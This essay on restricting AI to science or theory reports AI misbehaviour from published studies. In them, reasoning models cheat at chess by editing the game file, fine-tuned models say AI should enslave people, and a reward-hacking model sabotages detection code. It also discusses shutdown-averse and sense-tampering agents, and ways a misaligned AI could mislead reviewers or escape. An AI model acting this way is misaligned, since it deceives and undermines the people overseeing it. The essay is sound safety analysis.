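Hubinger took the case against modelling people from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main concern is that people need an independent check on an AI's work. They imagine planners using an AI to design a city's transport system. The planners first try it on invented cities, and the designs look good. This is more reassuring if the AI knows only about transport than if it also knows what planners like to see.

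Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and planners approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the AI has also learned what impresses planners, so that they approve 60 per cent of its bad designs despite being as careful as before, only 60 per cent of the approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If planners keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the AI until it passes, they also select for designs that fool them, though much more slowly than an AI that considers the planners' reactions each time it produces a design.

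Their other main concern was ordinary programming errors. As a toy example, they consider an AI whose objective has a plus or minus sign wrong. An AI that pursued the opposite of solving puzzles would be a smaller disaster than one that pursued the opposite of what people want. The worst outcomes require information about people, so an AI without it is less likely to produce them by mistake.

Leaving people out would also make some safety work harder, because an AI whose thinking is closely supervised during training will probably learn something about its supervisors. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. They also doubted that anyone could put an AI without human models to good use, since developers usually tell an AI what is useful by showing it what people want.

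### The chess analogy

Chess programs are the standard example of domain-limited systems that work. Gillen told simon he thought they were safe mainly because the legal moves are easy to specify, so developers can confine the program's search to them, and because modelling anything beyond the board brings no advantage.

Formal proof, like chess, has rules that define which moves are allowed, but rocket design doesn't. White has 20 legal opening moves in chess, but nobody could list all the ways to start designing an engine.

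The second property depends on how a program learns. A program trained against tired human opponents could gain by predicting their mistakes. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, so it had no other player to predict.

simon's argument that training would select against other thoughts applies best to a program like this. Suppose that doubling the program's thinking time would raise its score against its former self from 50 to 58 per cent. Spending 1 per cent of that time on something other than chess would then cost it about a tenth of a percentage point. It would take a few hundred thousand games to show such a small difference reliably, but AlphaZero played far more than that.

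A thought that came up in only one position in a million would barely hurt performance, so training would hardly select against it, but wouldn't reward it either. On simon's account, making the network bigger wouldn't lead it to form goals about the world, whereas Barnett had said that chess programs don't form such goals because they are too dumb.

The analogy fails when a general model does the task. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37 per cent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 per cent, for instance by editing the file that recorded where the pieces stood. Chess has clear rules, but giving these models a closed task didn't make them closed systems, because they had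 learned about files as well as chess.

### The simulation and the textbook

Barnett compared an AI whose objectives reach beyond its training domain to people who discover they live in a simulation and want to stop anyone from switching it off. simon agreed about people but not about an AI trained on mathematics in general.

People differ from a system that has only ever searched for proofs, which weakens the comparison. People would care about the off switch because they already want to go on living, and they could understand it because they have spent their lives dealing with hidden causes. Evolution selected them for coping with an unpredictable world. The system may have neither a wish to survive nor any way to represent a switch.

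However, a search process can use the outside world without representing it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an evolutionary search that had to produce an oscillating circuit without a capacitor. Such a search varies designs and keeps the ones that score best. The circuit it found looked as though it shouldn't work, but it turned out to be a crude radio that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplified them.

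The search was given no information about the nearby computers. It could exploit them because the researchers tested each design on a real circuit board, where radio signals affected the score. A simulator that left out radio waves would never have rewarded this circuit. Developers who want to confine an AI to mathematics therefore have to keep the outside world out of its scoring as well as its training data. Even a proof checker runs on a machine with limited time and memory, and a system could learn to exploit those limits without being given any information about them.

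Barnett's other reply was that people write the mathematics textbooks in the training data, and they use examples and analogies from the world. An exercise on compound interest shows that loans exist, and one on falling bodies gives the strength of gravity on Earth. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly noted that puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them.

This is a good reason not to claim that a mathematical AI knows nothing about people. But an AI can know that loans exist without knowing how to persuade a bank manager to approve one. simon thought that training on mathematics could lead to goals about the world only if the mathematics was very narrow, and probably only if it came from real-world data or had the AI study itself. Barnett accepted that an AI trained on textbooks without obvious references to the world would probably be more domain-limited, but he wasn't sure how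 much useful work it could do.

### A mathematical goal with physical means

A well-known thought experiment suggests that an AI could be dangerous even if its only goal were to answer a question in pure mathematics. In the chapter "Is the Default Outcome Doom?", Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. To pursue its goal, the AI turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who had wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

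Bostrom credits the thought experiment to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, though the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes this origin only as possible. The thought experiment correctly shows that the subject of a goal doesn't limit the means of reaching it. A proof is abstract, but finding one takes computers, which require metal and electricity.

But the disaster requires several further assumptions. One is that the AI has the goal of settling the question, using whatever computers that takes. A program that only ranks possible next steps in a proof may be very good at finding proofs without having that goal, and getting a bigger computer is not one of the steps it ranks.

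The AI must also know that it runs on a physical machine and that other matter could be turned into more machines. Bostrom writes that a sophisticated system could start by planning its own search, including which methods to try and how to use the available computing power. One possible plan would begin with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who might interrupt. But he thinks a machine would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's to conceive of such a plan. An AI that had learned only number theory would not have such a picture.

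Then the AI needs some way to act, and enough power to overcome everybody who objects. Finally, it needs a reason to keep going. Bostrom argues that even a limited goal could give it one, because the AI could always build more hardware to check its answer again, much as the system in the earlier example kept checking its furnace.

Turning the solar system into hardware to check a proof makes sense only to an AI that gives practically no weight to what it loses by checking. Suppose the AI starts with an even chance that its proof is wrong, and each independent check overlooks an error one time in a million. After the proof passes one check, the chance of an error is about one in a million, and after two it is about one in a trillion. If the AI values what it loses with each check at a billionth of the value of the answer, it will check twice and stop.

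Bostrom suggests ways to prevent the scenario, such as limiting the AI to certain resources and a fixed number of computing steps, or having it answer one question and then shut down. He warns that "certain resources" may be hard to define for an AI whose understanding of the world could change. He also describes a mathematics oracle that would accept only questions in a formal language. He classes existing oracles limited to one domain, such as pocket calculators, as tools. The thought experiment is therefore a much weaker argument against a program that knows only mathematics than against a general AI with a mathematical goal.

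### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A company could make a mathematical AI by *fine-tuning* a general model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. This is much cheaper than building one from scratch, but narrow fine-tuning can have surprisingly broad effects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions on other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed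 beforehand, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

Two comparison models didn't become misaligned. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code, but with the users in the examples requesting it for a computer security class. The assistant's apparent intentions therefore mattered more than the code itself.

They also fine-tuned a model to continue lists of numbers, using examples full of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. This model also became misaligned, but mainly when a question's format resembled the training examples. So fine-tuning can change how a general model talks about people even when every answer in the training set is a list of numbers.

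Other researchers have found similar effects with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on flawed solutions to mathematics problems expressed more malice elsewhere.

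In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setup closer to how companies train models for research. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated. They tested programming rather than proofs, but a general model that learned to exploit an error in a proof checker might change in a similar way.

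A plausible explanation is that a general model has learned from the internet how many kinds of people write, including malicious ones, and that training it on secretly flawed code makes it write more like someone who would produce such code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in 2025, when they identified a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that they associated with a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

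If this is right, emergent misalignment is only weak evidence against Hubinger's original proposal, because a network that has learned nothing but geometry has no malicious personas to adopt. The experiments count more against the simpler version, in which a company fine-tunes a general model on mathematics and assumes that only its mathematics will change. They don't show that good mathematical examples do harm, and the results from models trained on secure code suggest that they don't. But fine-tuning leaves most of what a model has already learned in place, so a model that produces only number theory may still retain what it learned about bank managers.

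### How AI came to do research mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from early 2024, came close to being trained only on mathematics. It combined a program that makes logical deductions with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated examples, without any human proofs. On 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a competition for school students, AlphaGeometry solved 25, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested that an AI trained in generated environments would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text, and AlphaGeometry fits that description well.

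AlphaProof, its successor in other branches of mathematics, was already less isolated. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. DeepMind trained its network first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on proofs that people had written in Lean. AlphaProof then practised on about 80 million formal problems, which a version of the general model Gemini had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

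A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. General models have since been used for research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes a paper by an unreleased research version of Claude that made significant progress on the distribution of prime numbers, but none on the Riemann hypothesis itself.

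| How developers make the system | What it could know about people | Level it has reached |
|---|---|---|
| Train it from scratch on generated problems | Next to nothing | Olympiad geometry |
| Train it on mathematical text and code, then on formal proofs | Whatever the texts reveal | Olympiad algebra and number theory |
| Give a general model further training | About as much as any chatbot | Research papers |

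The strongest systems for pure theory are therefore not domain-limited, even in mathematics, where staying in the domain should be easiest. Hubinger asked whether STEM AI would be training-competitive, and for now the answer is no. This doesn't rule out that a domain-limited system could do as well, because companies have spent far more on general models, which they can also sell for uses outside mathematics. But a company that wanted the best mathematical assistant in 2026 had little reason to train one from scratch.

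People can still limit what they accept from such a system. Bostrom points out that even an untrustworthy oracle can be useful if its answers are hard to find but easy to verify, as with many mathematical problems. Whether a proof passes a proof checker doesn't depend on the goals of the system that wrote it. If people looked only at whether the proof passed, each answer could give the system at most one bit of influence over them. But mathematicians also want to understand the proof, so they read explanations that no checker has verified.

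When checking takes a lot of resources, Bostrom suggests verifying a random sample. For example, if 50 of an oracle's 1,000 answers were wrong and people checked 60 at random, they would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding no errors. This works for unintentional mistakes, but a deceptive system might give correct answers only when it predicted that people could check them. The sample would then give false reassurance about the results that nobody can verify.

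### What theory alone could deliver

An assistant that did only mathematics could still be very useful. It could prove theorems, find faster algorithms and verify that software meets its specification. Given stored measurements, it could also do some empirical science. AlphaFold is a narrow system of this kind, although it depends on decades of experiments by human scientists.

Kumar and Garrabrant were less hopeful about how much this would help. They did not think it was obvious how to use an AI to bring about a good future, even if it could prove any theorem. People would first have to turn the problems they care about into precise questions that don't involve people. That is feasible for the equations of a rocket engine but much harder for the side effects of a drug.

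Restricting an assistant to mathematics also wouldn't make its results harmless. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. An AI that knew only number theory, and had no goals beyond it, might find a fast way to factor them. Anyone who had the method could then use it for their own goals, such as reading other people's messages.

An assistant of this kind could solve given equations for the fusion rocket's engine, and even Barnett conceded that this might be safe. It could not find out the conductivity of an alloy that nobody had measured, and it would not know which alloys the supplier could deliver.

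## AI that proposes experiments for people to carry out

An assistant that helps with a new alloy has to know about furnaces, suppliers and the people who deal with both. Developers could let it learn about the whole world and restrict only its actions. It would explain data, answer questions and suggest experiments, and people would decide which ones to run and carry them out. This is close to the assistant simon defended, except that it proposes experiments as well as theories.

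### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their system, which they call a Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world without acting in it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors.

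Bengio and colleagues think an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world) and *goal-directedness* (preferring some states of the world to others). They want the Scientist AI to have plenty of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals. Removing either affordances or goals should be enough in theory, but they limit both in case one protection fails.

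The system has two parts. The *world model* produces theories about what caused the data and gives each one a probability based on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial probability, so if two theories fit equally well and one is three bits shorter, the shorter one is eight times as probable. The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true.

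Suppose two theories about a new alloy have probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The more probable theory gives the alloy a 95 per cent chance of surviving a year in a reactor, and the other gives it a 5 per cent chance. The inference machine should give the weighted average, 85 per cent. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on just one of several good explanations, which might give 95 per cent without any sign that another theory predicts the alloy will probably fail.

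The Scientist AI also has to separate what is true from what people write. A language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. The world model would instead treat "someone wrote that this alloy is strong" as an observation with several possible causes, one of which is that the alloy is strong.

Each question would go to a fresh copy of the Scientist AI with no memory of earlier questions, so it would have nowhere to keep a long-term plan. The system needs knowledge of the world, and it affects the world through the people who run its experiments. But its training score depends only on a fixed collection of data, so nothing that happens after it answers can raise the score.

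Bengio and colleagues would train a network on imaginary results to teach it which experiments are informative. A program picks a possible experiment, draws a theory from the world model, and draws a result that could occur if the theory were true. It then scores the result by comparing its probability under that theory with its average probability under all the theories. In the earlier example, the test comes out positive with probability 0.9 under one theory and 0.1 under an equally likely rival. If the first theory is true, a positive result scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and a negative one scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The average score over many draws is about 0.53 bits, which is the expected information gain.

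Another network would then learn to propose experiments, suggesting the more informative ones more often. A separate copy of the Scientist AI would screen the proposals for danger before people carried them out.

Much of this was still a plan when the paper came out. Bengio and colleagues compare their approach to the way AI mastered Go, where a program can generate unlimited practice games from rules that fit on a page of code. But programmers already knew the rules of Go, while a Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of its world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of approach has generally done less well when the model has to be learned, and that researchers had tried its theory-generating methods only on short theories in particular subjects. As a first step, they therefore suggest fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate whether another AI's proposed action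 would do harm.

### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways their system could become an agent after all. The simplest is for a user to turn it into one by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. The surrounding program would then hold the goal and the memory, much as Albert's did. They propose using a second Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but add that no technical measure can prevent misuse without laws and international agreements.

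Asking for a complete plan is risky even without a loop. If a user wants a plan that will almost certainly produce a working rocket, the plans that best fit the request may include gaining money and influence, because these make success more likely. The AI could describe such a plan without wanting a rocket, but people who followed it would be pursuing instrumental goals on its advice.

Another problem comes from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of an answer *Y*, given the assumptions *X* in the question, is

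P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*).

If the assumptions are impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer is equally compatible with the training, so any stray tendency in the network could determine its answer. Bengio and colleagues want the system to refuse questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely improbable. This seems sensible, but scientists sometimes need to ask about ideas that look absurd given the existing evidence, so a strict limit could block some valuable questions.

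A theory in the world model might also fit the data while containing hidden instructions that served some goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that the preference for short theories makes this unlikely. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate scheme would take many more than ten. This is a good argument about theories, but the inference machine is a trained neural network, and the penalty for length does not apply to its internal workings. For the network, they rely on an argument much like Simon's about chess, that a network with limited computing power has none to spare for scheming. They say the threat needs more research.

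### The next experiment or a whole series

An AI that proposes experiments could also become agentic again because some of the best ways to gain information may involve changing things outside the experiment. Bengio and colleagues mention the danger that an AI would tamper with its sources of information, and they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can propose. The strength of the AI's incentive to tamper depends on how far ahead it plans.

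Suppose a laboratory can learn 0.5 bits a day with its present furnace. It could instead spend a day installing a better furnace, when it would learn nothing, and then learn 0.9 bits a day. An AI that ranks only the next day's work by expected information gain will never suggest installing the new furnace. If the AI compares three-day plans instead, it will suggest the new furnace, because the expected gain over three days is 1.8 bits with the new furnace and 1.5 with the old one.

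Asking for a furnace is harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to keeping the project running. Suppose the project could last 100 days, with a 2 per cent chance of someone cancelling it after each day. It will last about 43 days on average, so at 0.5 bits a day the AI can expect to learn about 22 bits, if the results don't overlap. If it could remove the risk of cancellation, it could expect 50 bits. An AI that maximises information over the whole project therefore has a reason to prevent cancellation, unlike one that only ranks tomorrow's experiments.

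Planning a series of experiments is riskier when the AI can choose from an open-ended set of actions, such as any proposal it can put into words for people to carry out. A program that can only choose between tests on a faulty rocket engine can't affect the budget, however far ahead it plans.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied an extreme version of this, an agent whose only goal is to learn. They usually start from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It needs more computation than any real machine could perform, and it sometimes fails to explore enough to find the best way to act. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with an online demonstration of such agents, explains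 that results like this helped motivate alternatives, including agents that seek knowledge.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent whose goal is to explore its world optimally, without a teacher or rewards. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future time. This works well if the environment contains no randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that in a random environment, an agent that looks for observations it can't predict may get stuck watching noise. For example, an agent that already knows a coin is fair can't predict any toss, but it would learn nothing new about the world from watching a million of them.

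Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by having the agent maximise information about which environment it is in. They showed that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it can't escape. This is prudent, but permanent shutdown looks like such a trap, since the agent would learn nothing afterwards.

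In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what would happen if agents could control their own senses. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that can replace what the agent observes with anything at all. They then also allowed the world to rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box | What changes if it can die |
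|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward | Gives itself the maximum reward | Behaves like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations | Makes itself observe success | Comes to resemble a survival agent |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Makes its observations easy to predict | Comes to resemble a survival agent |
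| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Avoids constant use of it | Keeps seeking knowledge, but more timidly |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If its average honest reward is *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that averages half the maximum reward, the threshold is two thirds.

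The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because invented observations teach it nothing about the world. This is encouraging for science, since such an agent has no reason to fool itself with fabricated data. However, Ring and Orseau mean only that the agent follows its designers' formula, which includes nothing about people. Most of their results are also informal arguments about idealised agents, so they are a guide to incentives but don't predict how a trained network will behave.

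A drive for knowledge could be harmful in a powerful enough system. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI trained to cure cancer that comes to value knowledge for its own sake. After escaping, it might build huge instruments to study particular wavelengths of starlight, even if people wanted the resources for something else.

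The prediction-seeking agent is a more relevant warning for the designers of a Scientist AI, because an AI that tried to be right as often as possible over many years could succeed by making the world more predictable. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want to train their system on a fixed dataset and not reward it for the accuracy of its later predictions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

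Even without such a reward, an answer can affect the world when people act on it. Suppose funders ask an AI whether a new fuel pump will work by next year. If the AI says that success is more likely than not, they will pay for the project, which then has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Otherwise they won't pay, and the chance is 10 per cent. Forecasts of 80 per cent and 10 per cent would both be accurate, so if the AI aims only to be accurate, something other than accuracy has to determine which one it gives.

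Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two remedies in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a paper about AI systems that only answer questions. One is a *counterfactual oracle*. After the AI answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everybody. Developers score the AI only on these hidden answers, by comparing them with what happens. Answers that people read don't affect the score, so the AI can't gain by influencing them. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. For the fuel pump, the right answer then depends on whether the funders would have paid without a forecast.

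This makes training slower. If the device hides one answer in 50, developers need 50 questions on average to get one score. Hiding answers also doesn't work when people have to use an answer to find out how good it is, as with a drug design, which they can't test without seeing it.

For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers and earns a score only for the result of that choice. Picking one of eight experiments conveys at most three bits, far too little to contain a persuasive essay. But somebody has to draw up the list, and the AI can't suggest an experiment that isn't on it.

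Bengio and colleagues would ask the Scientist AI about an imaginary world in which its answer is deleted immediately. This is similar to the counterfactual oracle, but it doesn't require developers to hide answers during training, because the training score never depends on later events. The imaginary world must be compatible with the data, because training doesn't determine the answer to a question with impossible assumptions.

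These remedies suit predictions such as an alloy's melting point, which people can measure without seeing the prediction. They help less when an AI proposes which experiment to run next, because the proposal is meant to change what people do.

### Whether people become the AI's instruments

Gillen and Barnett doubt that putting people between an AI and the world offers much protection if those people don't understand the work. They write that an AI that tells people what to teach it next is "using the human as a puppet". The same could be true of an AI that tells people which experiments to run, since a laboratory that always follows its advice is, in practice, letting the AI decide.

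Gillen and Barnett describe how a misaligned AI could exploit this. It could make one line of research look more promising than another, encourage a scientist to pursue a pet theory that leads nowhere, or design an electronic instrument that also sends messages by radio. Asking the AI to explain itself might not help, because they think explaining something to a person takes almost the same skills as misleading that person. They advise developers to stop using any AI whose research people don't understand.

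The objection is serious if the AI has aims of its own. If it has none, following its advice without understanding it is more like using a calculator, which can give a wrong answer but doesn't use people for its own ends. Bengio and colleagues are trying to build a system without aims, so the people who carry out the experiments would be a second safeguard in case that attempt failed.

People can also recognise some dangers without understanding the theory behind an experiment. A technician may not know why a test is informative but still notice that it requires a deadly virus, an unexplained internet connection or far more explosive than the previous one. An AI that depends on people for every physical action can't continue an experiment after they stop. Gillen and Barnett accept that close monitoring makes escape much harder and hinders research far less than it hinders escape.

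Human review gives more protection when the danger is visible in individual experiments. Suppose a harmful plan takes five experiments, and a reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising each as suspicious. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But if each experiment looks innocent and only the combination is harmful, a reviewer examining them one at a time may never notice. A laboratory therefore needs someone to review the whole series and consider what else its results could be used for.

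Reviewers could also reduce the AI's influence by asking for several proposals of similar value and choosing one at random. The AI could still shape the list, but it could less easily steer the laboratory through a particular sequence of experiments. The laboratory would lose little information if the proposals were about equally informative, and people could roughly check this by recalculating the expected information gain from the hypotheses the AI had stated.

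### What human-run experiments cost in speed

Careful review takes time, and so do experiments. If experiments take up 60 per cent of a project's time, an AI that did all the theoretical work instantly would make the project at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. The AI could speed it up further by choosing better experiments, so that the laboratory needed to run fewer.

| What the AI achieves | Time left from a 100-day project | Speed-up |
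|---|---|---|
| Instant theory | 60 days | 1.67 times |
| Instant theory and half as many experiments | 30 days | 3.3 times |
| Instant theory and a tenth as many experiments | 6 days | 17 times |
| Instant theory and an eighteenth as many experiments | 3.3 days | 30 times |

The last row is the speed-up that Gillen and Barnett consider for research on making AI safe. It would compress a year's work into about 12 days, so work done by hand could take at most 3.3 per cent of the original time. Safety research needs new mathematics, large tests and software engineering, and computers can run many of the tests. But even if people only read and approved proposals, 20 days of this in a project that used to take a year would limit the speed-up to about 18 times.

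Gillen and Barnett want such a large speed-up partly because they expect a less careful group to build a dangerous AI if safety research takes too long. A cancer laboratory isn't necessarily in such a race, and its patients would gain a great deal if a ten-year project took three years. Gillen and Barnett say that having people decide what an AI should learn is fine for some tasks, but that the trade-off becomes severe for the hardest ones.

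A laboratory could also save time by hiring more technicians and running experiments in parallel. But it would then have to choose each experiment before seeing the results of the others, so it may learn less, as with the tests on the faulty rocket engine.

Only part of the delay comes from using people instead of machines. Suppose that of the 60 days of experiments, people spend 40 handling samples and equipment and 20 waiting for reactions to finish. If theory is instant, the project takes 60 days with people running the experiments, and 20 with robots that do all the handling instantly. The project therefore takes three times as long with people at the bench as it would with full automation, which is a large slowdown but much smaller than one might infer from the thirtyfold figure.

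### Whether tools can compete with agents

A threefold difference could still be enough to make companies switch. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument is that an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read and carry out its advice, so its owner can do more with it.

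Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to make and how to improve its own design will learn faster than one that passively receives data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 furnace settings at which an alloy melts. It may need as many as 999 tests if it has to list them all in advance, but only 10 if it can choose each setting after seeing the last result, since it can then halve the range each time.

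This is a strong argument for letting software choose experiments, but a weaker one for letting it carry them out. The laboratory still needs only 10 tests if a program suggests each setting and a technician turns the dial. The program also doesn't need a goal concerning anything outside the furnace. Gwern's argument from intelligence is therefore compatible with a system like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, but his economic argument applies to it in full. Bengio and colleagues recognise that companies and countries are competing to build agents, and hope that a safer way to get many of the benefits would make it easier to agree on rules.

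Two systems from 2025 have already given useful advice to people who do the laboratory work. Both run language models in a loop that works towards a research goal chosen by people, so neither is a Scientist AI in Bengio's sense. Google's AI co-scientist uses several copies of its Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the winners. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in laboratory tests.

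In another test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days, its leading hypothesis matched the answer the team had reached through years of experiments but had not yet published. The DNA is carried in virus-like shells, which can enter different bacteria because they acquire tails from different viruses. Parts of the idea were already in the team's earlier papers, so the co-scientist had a good deal to build on. Its speed is also weak evidence of how long the whole discovery would have taken, because the team's experiments were needed to show that the hypothesis was right.

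Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, went through more of the research cycle. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, then proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. Robin analysed them, suggested a follow-up experiment to find out how the most promising drug worked, and proposed more candidates. One of these, ripasudil, did well in the next round of tests. Doctors in Japan already prescribed it for glaucoma, another eye disease.

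FutureHouse reported that the work took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper. People handled the cells, but Robin chose most of what they did with them. The tests could show only that ripasudil helped cells in a dish. Doctors would have to follow patients for years to find out whether it protects their sight, because the disease worsens slowly, and a faster Robin would not shorten that wait.
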